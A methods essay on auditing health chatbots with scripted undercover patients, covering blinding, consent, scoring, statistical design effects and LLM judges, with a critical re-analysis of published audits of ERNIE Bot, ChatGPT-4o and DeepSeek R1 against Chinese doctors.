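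Products may also route each message to one of several models. A simple question may go to a cheap, fast model and a difficult one to a slower model, and a safety filter may replace the reply to an alarming message with emergency numbers. A script that starts with a mild cough and later adds coughing up blood could pass through two models in one conversation, and testing either model alone would not reproduce this.

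An audit of what patients receive should use the app or website, on the same free or paid plan those patients use. The tester should record the date, plan, country and any model name shown on the screen, because the company may change the product during the study. The developer interface is still useful for finding out why a product fails. If the product handles a case badly but the model handles it well through the developer interface, the fault probably lies in the product's instructions, routing or filters.

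Using the product also helps with blinding, since the conversation reaches the model with the same hidden instructions as a patient's would. However, the company might also notice the test. It could spot 50 new accounts sending the same opening line from one university network, and its abuse filters might block or slow them. To reduce this risk, testers can spread the trials over several weeks and ordinary home connections. If they told the company beforehand, it could adjust the product for the scripted cases, much as a clinic could prepare for an announced visit.

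### Fresh accounts and cleared memory

Some chatbots store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. If a tester plays the tuberculosis patient on Monday and the headache patient on Tuesday from one account, the chatbot may treat the headache as a complication of tuberculosis. Repeating one script from one account is just as bad, because the first trial may affect the second, and researchers would then be counting one result twice.

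Using a new account for each trial is safest. If that is impractical, the tester can switch memory off and delete earlier conversations, but should first check that this works. On a spare account, the tester can mention an unusual fact, such as an allergy to kiwi fruit, then clear the memory and ask for a fruit salad recipe in a new conversation. If the chatbot leaves out kiwi because of the allergy, the memory was not cleared.

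Clean accounts make trials comparable, but they represent new users better than regular ones. If a woman has spent months asking a chatbot about her diabetes, its advice will take the diabetes into account, and may give it too much weight when she develops chest pain. To study this, researchers can give a second set of accounts the same scripted history, with some everyday questions about cooking or homework and perhaps one relevant illness. They should write this history carefully, since planted records exposed testers in general practice. Comparing the two sets would show how much memory changes the advice.

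### Blinding the scorer and the tester

Researchers' expectations can affect the result even when the doctor or chatbot is unaware of the test. A scorer who thinks one company's chatbot is careless may read an ambiguous reply as a missed emergency. Hua and colleagues' scoring was unblinded, so it carries this risk.

Before the transcripts are scored, an assistant should remove product names, put all the transcripts in the same typeface and layout, and shuffle them. A scorer who regularly uses a chatbot may still recognize it by the phrases it often repeats. To test the blinding, scorers can guess the product after each transcript. If they guess well, the blinding has partly failed. Kwan and colleagues used a related safeguard in India, where two doctors independently classified the labelled medicines and two pharmacists did the same for loose pills. Independent scoring helps catch one person's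 mistakes, but not a prejudice that both scorers share.

Testers can also influence the result if they know the hypothesis. A tester who expects free chatbots to be worse than paid ones might answer the free chatbots' questions more curtly. One study tested whether Indian providers treated men and women with suspected tuberculosis differently. The field team that assigned testers to providers did not know about that comparison, so it could not have deliberately sent male testers to better clinics.

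Researchers can keep a chatbot tester from knowing the hypothesis, but usually not which product is being tested, because its name is on the screen. They could hide the name by relaying messages through their own website, as in Google's video study, but then they would no longer be testing the product as patients use it. It seems better to accept that testers know the name and have someone who sees only the tester's messages check them against the script.

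### Consent and deception

Undercover visits deceive doctors, and ethics committees have dealt with this in several ways. Luck and Peabody asked each physician in advance, and 144 of 163 agreed to see testers at some point over two academic years. In *Does increased provider effort improve quality of care?*, facility managers gave written consent one to four months before the visits without learning which illnesses the testers would present. Aujla and colleagues recommend this kind of advance consent.

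Kwan and colleagues did not ask providers in Mumbai and Patna for consent, and ethics committees in Montreal and Delhi approved this. Many of the providers were meeting at professional associations and taking part in tuberculosis programmes at the time. Asking for consent could have led them to warn one another, which would have made detection more likely and the results less reliable. The committees also accepted that the visits posed no more than minimal risk to providers or testers, partly because of evidence from the Delhi pilot. Wiseman and colleagues mention that such studies further protect providers by reporting results for groups rather than individuals.

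Testers also need protection, which is one reason they decline invasive procedures. In the study that asked facility managers for consent, testers accepted finger-prick tests but refused X-rays and blood draws from a vein.

Even when doctors consent to undercover visits, the visits may burden other patients. In *CMC letter to Clancy re Patient Experience Study* (2015), a committee complained that actors in a study by Saul Weiner had taken real appointments from American veterans and tied up laboratory tests. The actors had posed as veterans and worn hidden microphones. The doctors had been warned about the study, but the veterans waiting for appointments had not agreed to it. A few visits per clinic will rarely delay anyone for long, but the objection is stronger where appointments are scarce.

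Testing a fully automated chatbot deceives no clinician and takes no appointment from a patient. The company might object to being tested without permission, but it offers the product to the public, who have a strong interest in knowing whether the advice is safe. Its terms of use may forbid automated or fictitious conversations, so researchers should take legal advice and describe the plan to an ethics committee. Unlike a village doctor, the company will usually be named in the results, so it is fair to show it the transcripts before publication and correct any errors it finds.

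Services that combine software with people are harder cases. A chatbot may pass a patient with chest pain to a nurse, or a safety team may read a conversation that mentions suicide. The tester would then be deceiving someone who hasn't consented and who might otherwise be helping a real patient. Testers can't always tell when a person has taken over. The online doctors in the Chinese telemedicine study also consulted by phone, and the testers recorded those exchanges with screenshots, as they would have with a chatbot.

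Researchers should therefore find out before the study which services employ human staff, and treat those services as clinics when they apply for ethical approval. With other services, the script can end as soon as the chatbot offers a transfer, with the offer recorded as its recommendation. If a person joins without warning, the tester should say at once that this is a test and that nobody is ill. Testers should never give a real address when simulating an emergency, since someone might send an ambulance.

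## Scoring a consultation and choosing how many to run

Researchers give each transcript a few scores, then work out how far those scores apply to patients they did not test. Choices at both steps can change which provider ranks higher.

### What to count

Checklist completion is the share of recommended questions and examinations that the provider carried out. *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) scored Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on a full checklist and on a shorter list of essential items. Both lists included recommended laboratory tests, so the chatbot could earn points by ordering tests as well as asking questions. Researchers should drop physical examinations from a chatbot's checklist or give credit for advising the patient to have them.

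A badly worded checklist item can make the score depend on the illness instead of the provider. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models explain discharge instructions to simulated hospital patients. One item scored models on whether they had discussed the procedures performed, even when the patient had received only medicines. Models therefore scored higher on joint replacements than on infections, although the simulated patients understood about as much in both cases.

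Researchers scoring diagnoses must decide how many guesses to allow. Si and colleagues had testers ask for a diagnosis at the end of the consultation, and gave credit if at least one of the chatbot's answers was right. That rule favours a chatbot that lists six possibilities over a doctor who names one. When the team counted only the first diagnosis, ERNIE Bot's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 55.5%. Researchers must also decide whether to count visits in which the provider gives no diagnosis. In Madhya Pradesh, leaving out those visits tripled the share scored as correct.

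Scoring correct management requires a rule for vague advice. "A doctor may want to order a chest X-ray" is weaker than "Get a chest X-ray this week", and a chatbot may write the first sentence about five different tests. A sensible rule is to count only what the chatbot tells this patient to do. For drugs, Si and colleagues again gave credit if the list included one recommended medicine, whatever else was on it.

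The extra items count as unnecessary care. Researchers can record whether there were any, or count them, which distinguishes one needless blood test from six. Neither measure distinguishes a vitamin pill from a steroid, so harmful medicines need to be recorded separately. Daniels, Kwan and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients to assess gender differences*, recorded steroids and one class of antibiotics separately because both can mask the symptoms of tuberculosis and delay diagnosis.

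### Why a single score can mislead

It is tempting to combine these outcomes into one score, but the ranking may then depend on the weights. Take two invented providers and subtract a penalty for harmful medicines from the share of correct management:

Score = correct management − weight × harmful medicines

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct management | 80% | 55% |
| Harmful medicine given | 40% | 5% |
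| Score with a weight of 0.5 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Score with a weight of 1 | 40 | 50 |

Provider A ranks above Provider B if a harmful medicine counts half as much as correct management. The order reverses once that weight exceeds about 0.7, so B ranks higher if the two count equally.

The same thing can happen with real results. Si and colleagues compared primary care doctors in the Chinese city of Luohe with ChatGPT-4o. The doctors prescribed a right drug in 10% of visits and an inappropriate one in 20%. ChatGPT prescribed a right drug in 100% and an inappropriate one in 67.5%. ChatGPT scores higher unless the penalty for an inappropriate drug is nearly twice the credit for a right one.

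Kwan and colleagues think there may be no single correct answer to who is the better doctor, and they recommend publishing each component of the score separately. In their data from Patna, providers who managed tuberculosis correctly were, if anything, slightly more likely to also give unnecessary antibiotics. A middling total could therefore describe a doctor who prescribed carefully but missed the tuberculosis, or one who diagnosed it but overprescribed.

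A long list of separate scores is hard to use. Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPI*, rated conversations between language models and simulated patients on 105 dimensions, then averaged them into 29 categories and seven broader groups to make the results readable. For an audit, reporting four or five component scores and the weight at which the ranking reverses would be enough for readers to apply their own priorities.

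Averaging over providers raises a similar problem. Kwan and colleagues imagine a village with two doctors, one scoring 0 and the other 100. The average doctor scores 50, but if 80% of patients go to the better one, the average patient receives care that scores 80. In Patna, the team weighted clinics by the number of people in the waiting room and found that the average patient received better care than the average provider gave.

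A chatbot audit needs to weight its results by how many people use each product and how common each type of case is. If most people use the free version, its results should count for more in an estimate of the advice the public receives. A test made up half of emergencies can compare two chatbots fairly, but it cannot show how often users get bad advice, because most users don't have an emergency.

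### From doctors to chatbots

With all its subscripts, the regression that Kwan and colleagues use to explain differences in care is:

Quality(i,j,k,t) = α + β × Provider(i,t) + γ × Patient(j,t) + δ × Facility(k,t) + ε(i,j,k,t)

Provider i sees patient j at facility k on date t. The constant α is the expected quality when every trait has its reference value, for example when the provider is untrained and the clinic is rural. The coefficients β, γ and δ measure the effects of the provider's, patient's and facility's traits, and ε again covers everything unmeasured.

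Good designs change one factor and hold the others constant. In India, researchers sent standardized patients to the same doctors in their public and private clinics. The doctors were more likely to manage the case correctly in their private clinics. Since the doctor and the case were the same, the difference must come from the setting and its incentives.

In Nairobi, providers in crowded clinics asked fewer questions, probably because those clinics differed in some way other than crowding. When Kwan and colleagues compared busy and quiet days at the same clinic, they found no relationship between crowding and the number of questions asked. In Mumbai, the team randomly assigned testers to morning or evening visits, and providers did worse in the evening (p = 0.0007).

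A version for chatbots could look like this:

Quality = α + β × Version + γ × Patient + Case + Wording + Repeat

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Version | The product, plan, model and date, including the company's hidden instructions |
| Patient | Traits that researchers vary on purpose, such as age or income |
| Case | How much easier or harder this illness is than the average one |
| Wording | How much one way of describing the case changes the result |
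| Repeat | What still differs when everything above is the same |

Facility doesn't need a separate term, because the app is part of the version. Wording does, because patients with the same traits can describe the same illness very differently. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* (2026) contrasts a patient who takes "my morning pill for my nerves" with one who reports 20 mg of fluoxetine for generalized anxiety disorder. If only the wealthy patients in an audit use clinical wording, the effect of vocabulary will look like an effect of wealth.

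Case and Wording have no coefficients because researchers usually treat the ten cases and their wordings as a sample from all those they could have used. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model of this kind, in which each group of related questions gets its own random shift up or down. Researchers comparing several chatbots should also let the shift differ by version, since one chatbot may be good with chest pain and another with sick children.

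### Why 200 trials can be worth 19

In a clinic survey, each new provider adds information about providers in general. But repeating a script with one chatbot shows how consistent its responses are, not how it would handle another illness or the same illness described differently.

The loss of information depends on the within-case correlation, ρ (rho). *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* gives the standard definition, where b is the variance between groups, here cases, and w is the variance within them, here between repeats of one case:

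ρ = b ÷ (b + w)

If a chatbot gets some cases right every time and the others wrong every time, ρ is 1 and repeats add nothing. If it has the same chance of success on every case, ρ is 0 and each repeat counts in full. The design effect then gives the factor by which to divide the number of trials, where m is the number of trials per case:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Ten cases run 20 times each, with a ρ of 0.5, have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 200 trials therefore carry as much information as 200 ÷ 10.5, or about 19, independent ones. If the chatbot is right in 70% of trials, a team that treats all 200 as independent will report a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76%. Adjusting for the design effect widens it to about 49% to 91%. That is probably still too narrow, because common methods for grouped data need roughly 50 groups to be reliable, according to *GYROval*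 (2026), a test of cultural values in language models.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the uncertainty on a reading test with several questions about each passage and found it was three times larger than the usual formula gave.

More repeats would hardly help. Running each of the ten cases 1,000 times would still give the information of just under 20 independent trials. Spreading the same 200 trials over more cases helps a great deal:

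| Cases × runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Margin of error at 70% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 10.5 | 19 | ±21 points |
| 20 × 10 | 5.5 | 36 | ±15 points |
| 50 × 4 | 2.5 | 80 | ±10 points |
| 100 × 2 | 1.5 | 133 | ±8 points |
| 200 × 1 | 1 | 200 | ±6 points |

A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible guess. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI systems up to 64 times on each of a set of research and reasoning tasks and found correlations between runs of the same task of about 0.30 to 0.77. The correlation may be higher in medical conversations. Bean and colleagues' simulated conversations gave mostly all-or-nothing results, which imply a correlation of at least about 0.85 for the level of care. At 0.85, the 200 trials would provide only as much information as about 12 independent ones.

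Some repetition still makes sense, because a new case takes experts' time to write and review, while another run takes a few minutes. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Running each question twice reduces the variance by a third, running it four times reduces it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeats also expose dangerous inconsistency. If a chatbot sends a patient with a heart attack to hospital in only 16 of 20 runs, a single run would probably miss the failure.

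The design effect matters when researchers want to generalize beyond their own cases. A regulator testing whether a chatbot handles one emergency should run that case many times. Even then, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

Repeating one message also measures only how the chatbot responds to that message, so it is better to write five versions of each case and run each four times than to run one version 20 times. In Bean and colleagues' headache scenario, small differences in wording changed the advice.

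McKinney and colleagues suggest adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, as another way to reduce variation between runs. Miller advises against this, and that advice seems right for an audit. A chatbot might get half its cases right 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. With the randomness removed, it may give its most likely answer every time and score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. The repeats would agree perfectly, but the average would depend far more on which cases the researchers picked. Patients using an app usually can't change the setting anyway.

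### Testing for unequal treatment

To find out whether a chatbot treats some patients worse than others, researchers keep the illness the same and vary a trait that should not matter. They can vary several traits at once. For example, combining sex (male or female), income (wealthy or poor) and location (town or village) makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles. With 50 trials of each profile, researchers can compare 200 wealthy patients with 200 poor ones, then use the same 400 trials to compare men with women and town with village. Three separate experiments of that size would take 1,200 trials. Si and colleagues used six traits, which make 64 profiles.

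In the regression, γ is the difference each trait makes. The design effect reduces the precision of this estimate less than that of an overall average, because every case appears with both wealthy and poor patients, so a hard case lowers both groups' averages. But a study of only two illnesses cannot show whether the difference would hold for others.

This kind of test is harder in a clinic, where a tester cannot change sex between visits. Daniels and colleagues compared the treatment of men and women with suspected tuberculosis in 2,602 visits in Mumbai and Patna, but they had only 24 testers, eight of them women. One unusually convincing man could have affected a hundred visits, so the team calculated uncertainty by tester instead of by visit. It found no difference in correct management (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.45), although the interval is compatible with a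 moderate difference in either direction.

Supervisors had not assigned the testers at random, so Daniels and colleagues also checked whether men had gone to better clinics. For each case, they compared providers who had seen a man with those who had seen a woman, looking at how each group treated the other cases. If the men had gone to better clinics, the providers who saw them should have done better on the other cases too, but the team found no such pattern. With a chatbot, a computer can assign the patient profile at random, and one tester can type as any of the patients.

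The point at which testers reveal a trait also affects which biases a study can detect. Si and colleagues' testers gave their age and sex at the start but didn't mention income and insurance until the chatbot was about to prescribe medicines. This order is natural in a consultation, but a chatbot can't ask poor patients fewer questions until it has been told their income. Such a study can therefore detect unequal prescribing by income but may miss unequal history-taking.

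Six traits and eight outcomes make 48 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three would look significant by chance even if the chatbot treated everyone alike, so researchers should name the most important comparisons in advance. They should also distinguish bias from medically justified differences in treatment. Chest pain is more likely to mean heart disease at 65 than at 55, so a chatbot that takes age into account may be giving better care.

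### Catching silent updates

McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version of the model to guard against unannounced updates, but apps rarely offer one. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao through their consumer apps and found no identifier more exact than the displayed model name.

Shuffling the trials keeps testers from mistaking a chatbot update for another effect. If testers ran all the poor patients in January and all the wealthy ones in February, an update between the two would look like discrimination. For the same reason, testers comparing products should run them in the same weeks.

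Researchers can detect an update to the chatbot by repeating the same cases in dated rounds and comparing the results case by case. With 50 cases run four times in each round, a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between runs of the same case, and about 70% correct, chance alone would rarely change the average score by more than about 6 percentage points. If each round used different cases, the figure would be about 14 points, because one set might be harder than the other.

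A larger change could still come from the scoring. Evaluators can check for this by running a locked version of the model through the developer interface in every round. If the locked model's results shift too, the scorers have probably become stricter or more lenient. If only the app's results shift, the company has probably changed the product.

### Human scorers and model judges

Few doctors have time to read thousands of transcripts, so researchers often have a second language model score them. To check such a judge, they compare its scores with those of clinicians on a sample. The simplest measure is the share of items on which the two agree, but that can be high by chance. If 95% of replies are harmless, a judge that calls every reply harmless will agree with the clinicians 95% of the time while missing every harmful one. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

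κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that calls everything harmless has a kappa of 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a less extreme case in which 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.4% agreement between a judge and trained annotators on 3,864 items, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answer was yes.

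Human scorers also disagree with one another, so the fairest way to assess a judge is to compare its agreement with human scorers to their agreement with each other. Jang and colleagues measured both, as did *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of conversations about health misinformation in which three doctoral students in health informatics rated the replies.

| What they scored | Agreement between humans | Agreement between judge and humans |
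|---|---|---|
| Whether the model covered a topic (Jang and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Whether the simulated patient understood (Jang and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Whether the hospital notes support a claim (Jang and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Whether a claim is appropriate, questionable or harmful (Jang and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Overall quality of a reply (*Ask or Answer*) | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.55 |

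All the figures are corrected for chance, but by different methods, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The judge fell short of the humans in every row. In Jang and colleagues' study, it came fairly close on factual items but did worse on harm, mostly because it flagged harm where physicians did not.

Agreement between LLM judges and humans also varies by judge and by criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for a Gemini judge and 0.56 for a Kimi judge, and it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion.

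The best result for model judges comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), in which a group of models agreed with expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. But the second panel scored only 30 cases, and the task, diagnosing hospital patients, involved no conversation.

A judge's false alarms inflate the measured rate of harm most when harm is rare. Suppose 2% of transcripts contain a harmful recommendation, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 6.7% of all transcripts, more than three times the true rate. A clinician should therefore read every flagged transcript, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed. A model can more safely score checklist items such as "asked about night sweats".

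McKinney and colleagues advise using the same judge throughout a study and choosing one from a different model family than the chatbots it scores. Fajardo and colleagues used judges from Google's Gemini 2.5 family to score nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's models still scored highest in most areas, so any favouritism did not determine the ranking, but it may have raised Gemini's score.

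Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for asking a different judge, for the same reason that repeating one case is a poor substitute for running new ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

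## Patient audits of ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Yafei Si and colleagues used standardized patients to evaluate Chinese doctors before using them to evaluate chatbots. They have published two chatbot studies, one of ChatGPT and a larger one of Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The chatbots gave the correct diagnosis more often than doctors usually do, but in most conversations they also recommended something the patient did not need. Both results are partly due to how the testers phrased their questions and how the researchers scored the answers.

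### Nine diseases and ChatGPT-3.5

In *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, in August 2023. They asked it to act as a doctor in a low- or middle-income country. Patients don't normally tell a doctor what role to play, so this was not quite an undercover visit. Trained testers described their main complaint, gave scripted answers to ChatGPT's questions and wrote down every diagnosis and medicine it suggested. They ran each of nine cases three times, for 27 trials.

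A working-paper version, *Quality and Accountability of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Healthcare* (2024), gives the results by disease as percentages. The table converts these into numbers of trials out of three.

| Disease | Correct diagnosis | Correct medicine | Unnecessary or harmful medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable angina | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Asthma | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
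| Postpartum depression | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pharyngitis (sore throat) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Syphilis | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Genital herpes | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Child diarrhea | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Pulmonary tuberculosis | 0 | 0 | 3 |

ChatGPT included a correct diagnosis in 20 of the 27 trials (74%), or 18 if only its first suggestion counts. Si and colleagues report a correct medicine in 22 trials (82%), but their results by disease add up to 19 (70%). ChatGPT suggested at least one unnecessary or harmful medicine in 23 trials (85%), including 16 of the 20 with a correct diagnosis (80%). Si and colleagues report this last figure as 59% because they divide by all 27 trials.

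ChatGPT did worst on tuberculosis, the illness that undercover patients have most often presented in studies of clinics. It missed the diagnosis and recommended unsuitable medicines every time. To keep the prompts simple, Si and colleagues did not have the testers say where they lived. A place name might have helped, although ChatGPT had already been told that it was supposed to be working in a poorer country.

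Si and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT handled noncommunicable diseases better than infectious ones, perhaps because its training data came mostly from rich countries. They counted pharyngitis as noncommunicable, though most sore throats come from infections. If pharyngitis is moved to the infectious group, ChatGPT still diagnosed noncommunicable diseases more reliably (12 of 12 trials against 8 of 15), but the result for unnecessary medicines reverses. These were more common with infectious diseases in the original grouping (100% against 73%) and are less common after the move (80% against 92%). A finding that reverses when one disease with three trials is reclassified is not reliable, and nine diseases are too few to support a general claim about either group.

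Si and colleagues did not test doctors themselves, so they compared ChatGPT with providers in earlier research in China, India and Kenya. Those providers reached the correct diagnosis in 12% to 52% of visits and gave unnecessary care in 28% to 64%, but they saw a different mix of cases. A mix with more tuberculosis and less diabetes would have made ChatGPT look much worse. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a larger sample for a direct comparison.

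They were also surprised that ChatGPT's answers varied when they repeated a case, but the variation between diseases was more important. For eight of the nine diseases, the diagnosis was either right in all three trials or wrong in all three, so the 27 trials provide little more information than nine would.

### ERNIE Bot and the 64 patients

For the larger study, Si and colleagues tested the free version of ERNIE Bot 3.5 between December 2023 and April 2024, when it was one of China's most popular chatbots. Two trained testers typed to it in Mandarin. One posed as a patient with unstable angina whose chest pain had grown more frequent, and the other as a patient with asthma.

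Each case had 64 versions, covering every combination of six two-valued traits: sex, age (55 or 65), household wealth, type of health insurance, urban or rural residence, and urban or rural *hukou*, the household registration that affects access to public services in China. Testing each version of the two cases three times gave 384 trials. The testers cleared the chatbot's memory and opened a new chat before each trial, and the researchers compared its advice with Chinese clinical guidelines.

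| ERNIE Bot | Angina | Asthma | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of full checklist completed | 17.6% | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Share of essential items completed | 35.4% | 5.1% | 20.3% |
| Correct diagnosis | 76.6% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Correct medicine | 94.8% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 96.9% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| At least one inappropriate medicine | 52.6% | 63.0% | 57.8% |

ERNIE Bot covered about four of the 22 checklist items for angina and about two of the 20 for asthma. A chatbot cannot do some items, such as listening to the chest, but these make up less than a fifth of either list. ERNIE Bot scored low mainly because it asked few of the recommended questions.

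Si and colleagues credit ERNIE Bot's accurate diagnoses to pattern recognition, and worry that a chatbot that asks so few questions will miss other illnesses the patient doesn't mention. Part of the accuracy may instead come from listing several diagnoses. Chest pain and breathlessness have a limited number of common causes, so a list is likely to include the right one even if the chatbot asks nothing. When only the first diagnosis counted, ERNIE Bot's accuracy was 55.5%.

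On average, ERNIE Bot recommended 3.1 tests and 4.1 medicines per patient, and in one trial it recommended 14 medicines. Si and colleagues suggest that chatbots overprescribe because nobody holds them accountable and because their training data may favor exhaustive investigation. The experiment tested neither idea. The usual financial explanation for doctors' overtreatment is hard to apply here, since ERNIE Bot earned nothing from the drugs it recommended.

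The exact rates of unnecessary care are also a little uncertain. The main text of the working-paper version, *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (2025), gives rates of 91.9% for unnecessary tests and 57.8% for inappropriate medicines, but the supplement gives 85.4% and 60.2% without explaining the difference.

### Two conversations in detail

The supplement includes one full conversation for each of the two diseases. In the angina conversation, ERNIE Bot asked about other symptoms, chronic illnesses, smoking and drinking. It told the patient that the symptoms were consistent with heart disease, which the study lists as a partially correct diagnosis, and advised going to hospital as soon as possible for an electrocardiogram and a heart ultrasound. It did not recommend any medicine until the tester asked for a diagnosis and medication advice. It then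 replied with "unstable angina" and four types of heart medicine, starting with aspirin.

Without that last request, the conversation would have ended with a sensible referral and no prescription. Requests for medicine probably raised both ERNIE Bot's rate of correct prescriptions and its rate of inappropriate ones, so neither rate measures what the chatbot does for a patient who only reports chest pain.

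The asthma conversation went wrong for a different reason: the tester departed from the published script. When ERNIE Bot asked whether the patient had any allergies, such as allergic rhinitis (an allergic runny nose), the tester said no. In the script, the patient and his mother have both had allergic rhinitis for years, which is a useful clue to asthma. The tester also said that his brother had the same breathing problem. The asthma script doesn't mention a brother, but the angina script does.

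ERNIE Bot wrongly concluded that the patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease often caused by smoking or polluted air. But the tester had just departed from the script by denying the fact that might have led the chatbot to asthma. This was one conversation out of 384, so it doesn't show how often testers made such errors. Since a chatbot study saves every word, Si and colleagues could check the other conversations and report the rate.

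The same conversation shows how ERNIE Bot could prescribe correctly more often than it diagnosed correctly. For COPD, it recommended drugs that open the airways and steroids that reduce inflammation, both of which the study lists as correct treatments for asthma. It also suggested ibuprofen or indomethacin, which belong to the same family as aspirin, a drug the study lists as unnecessary or harmful in asthma. Under the study's rules, a patient could receive a wrong diagnosis, a prescription counted as correct and an inappropriate medicine in one consultation.

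### Older and wealthier patients

ERNIE Bot diagnosed 82.3% of the 65-year-olds correctly and 72.4% of the 55-year-olds (p = 0.021). It recommended 3.26 tests to wealthier patients and 2.93 to poorer ones (p = 0.009), and 4.45 medicines compared with 3.73 (p < 0.001). Sex, residence and *hukou* made no detectable difference. It recommended slightly more medicines to patients with the more generous insurance for urban employees, but the difference was no longer significant after Si and colleagues adjusted for the other traits.

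Only the difference in medicines by wealth remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the study's 48 comparisons. The result for age may be due to chance or may be medically justified.

The difference in tests is harder to explain. In both published conversations, ERNIE Bot recommended its main tests before the tester mentioned money, so it can't have based them on the patient's income.

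Si and colleagues describe the pattern as overserving the wealthy, and say these patients inevitably run a higher risk of inappropriate medicines. The data support the claim of overserving better than the claim of higher risk. Wealthier patients were 8.3 percentage points more likely to be given an inappropriate medicine, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 18.0. Poorer patients were no less likely to get a correct diagnosis or a correct medicine.

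It is also debatable whether this is discrimination. In both published conversations, the patient says that money is tight in the same message that asks about medicines, and a considerate doctor might respond by naming fewer. Si and colleagues plan to give chatbots an explicit budget, which would help show whether the chatbots cut useful or useless drugs when a patient has less to spend.

### Against doctors in Luohe

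In February 2025 the team ran the same two cases with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and primary care doctors in Luohe, a city of about 2.4 million people in central China. Eight testers completed 40 trials with each chatbot and 40 visits to randomly sampled doctors.

| | Doctors (40) | ERNIE Bot (384) | ChatGPT-4o (40) | DeepSeek R1 (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of full checklist completed | 26.1% | 14.5% | 41.3% | 47.8% |
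| Correct diagnosis, anywhere in the list | 25.0% | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Correct diagnosis, first one only | 25.0% | 55.5% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Correct medicine | 10.0% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35.0% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate medicine | 20.0% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Medicines per patient | 0.65 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

Because different testers used ERNIE Bot about a year earlier, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are the fairer comparison with the doctors. Both asked more of the recommended questions than the doctors did, so guessing alone can't explain their better diagnoses.

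The doctors and their hospitals had consented in writing without knowing which diseases the testers would present. This consent is unlikely to explain the doctors' poor results, since it should, if anything, have made them look better. However, the paper does not report how often doctors recognized the testers.

Si and colleagues defend giving credit for one correct item in a list as common in standardized-patient studies, though lenient by the standards of rich countries. But those studies test doctors, who name only one or two diagnoses or medicines. They also rescored the chatbots on their first diagnosis and first medicine alone, and say that accuracy dropped "only slightly". Accuracy fell by 22 points for ERNIE Bot and 17.5 for ChatGPT, which is not slight, but all three chatbots stayed far ahead of the doctors' 25%.

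That lead depends heavily on asthma. The supplement's percentages fit 22 asthma visits and 18 angina visits, although the paper says there were 20 of each. The doctors diagnosed none of the 22 asthma patients and 10 of the 18 angina patients.

| First diagnosis correct | Doctors | ERNIE Bot | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angina | 55.6% | 57.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Asthma | 0% | 53.6% | 70.0% | 100% |

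ERNIE Bot diagnosed angina no more accurately than the doctors did. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were 24 percentage points more accurate than the doctors, but there were so few trials that the confidence intervals overlap (30% to 81% for doctors and 61% to 99% for each chatbot). The scoring may also have been too strict with the doctors, because it counted "myocardial ischemia" as an incorrect diagnosis. That term means a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, which causes angina.

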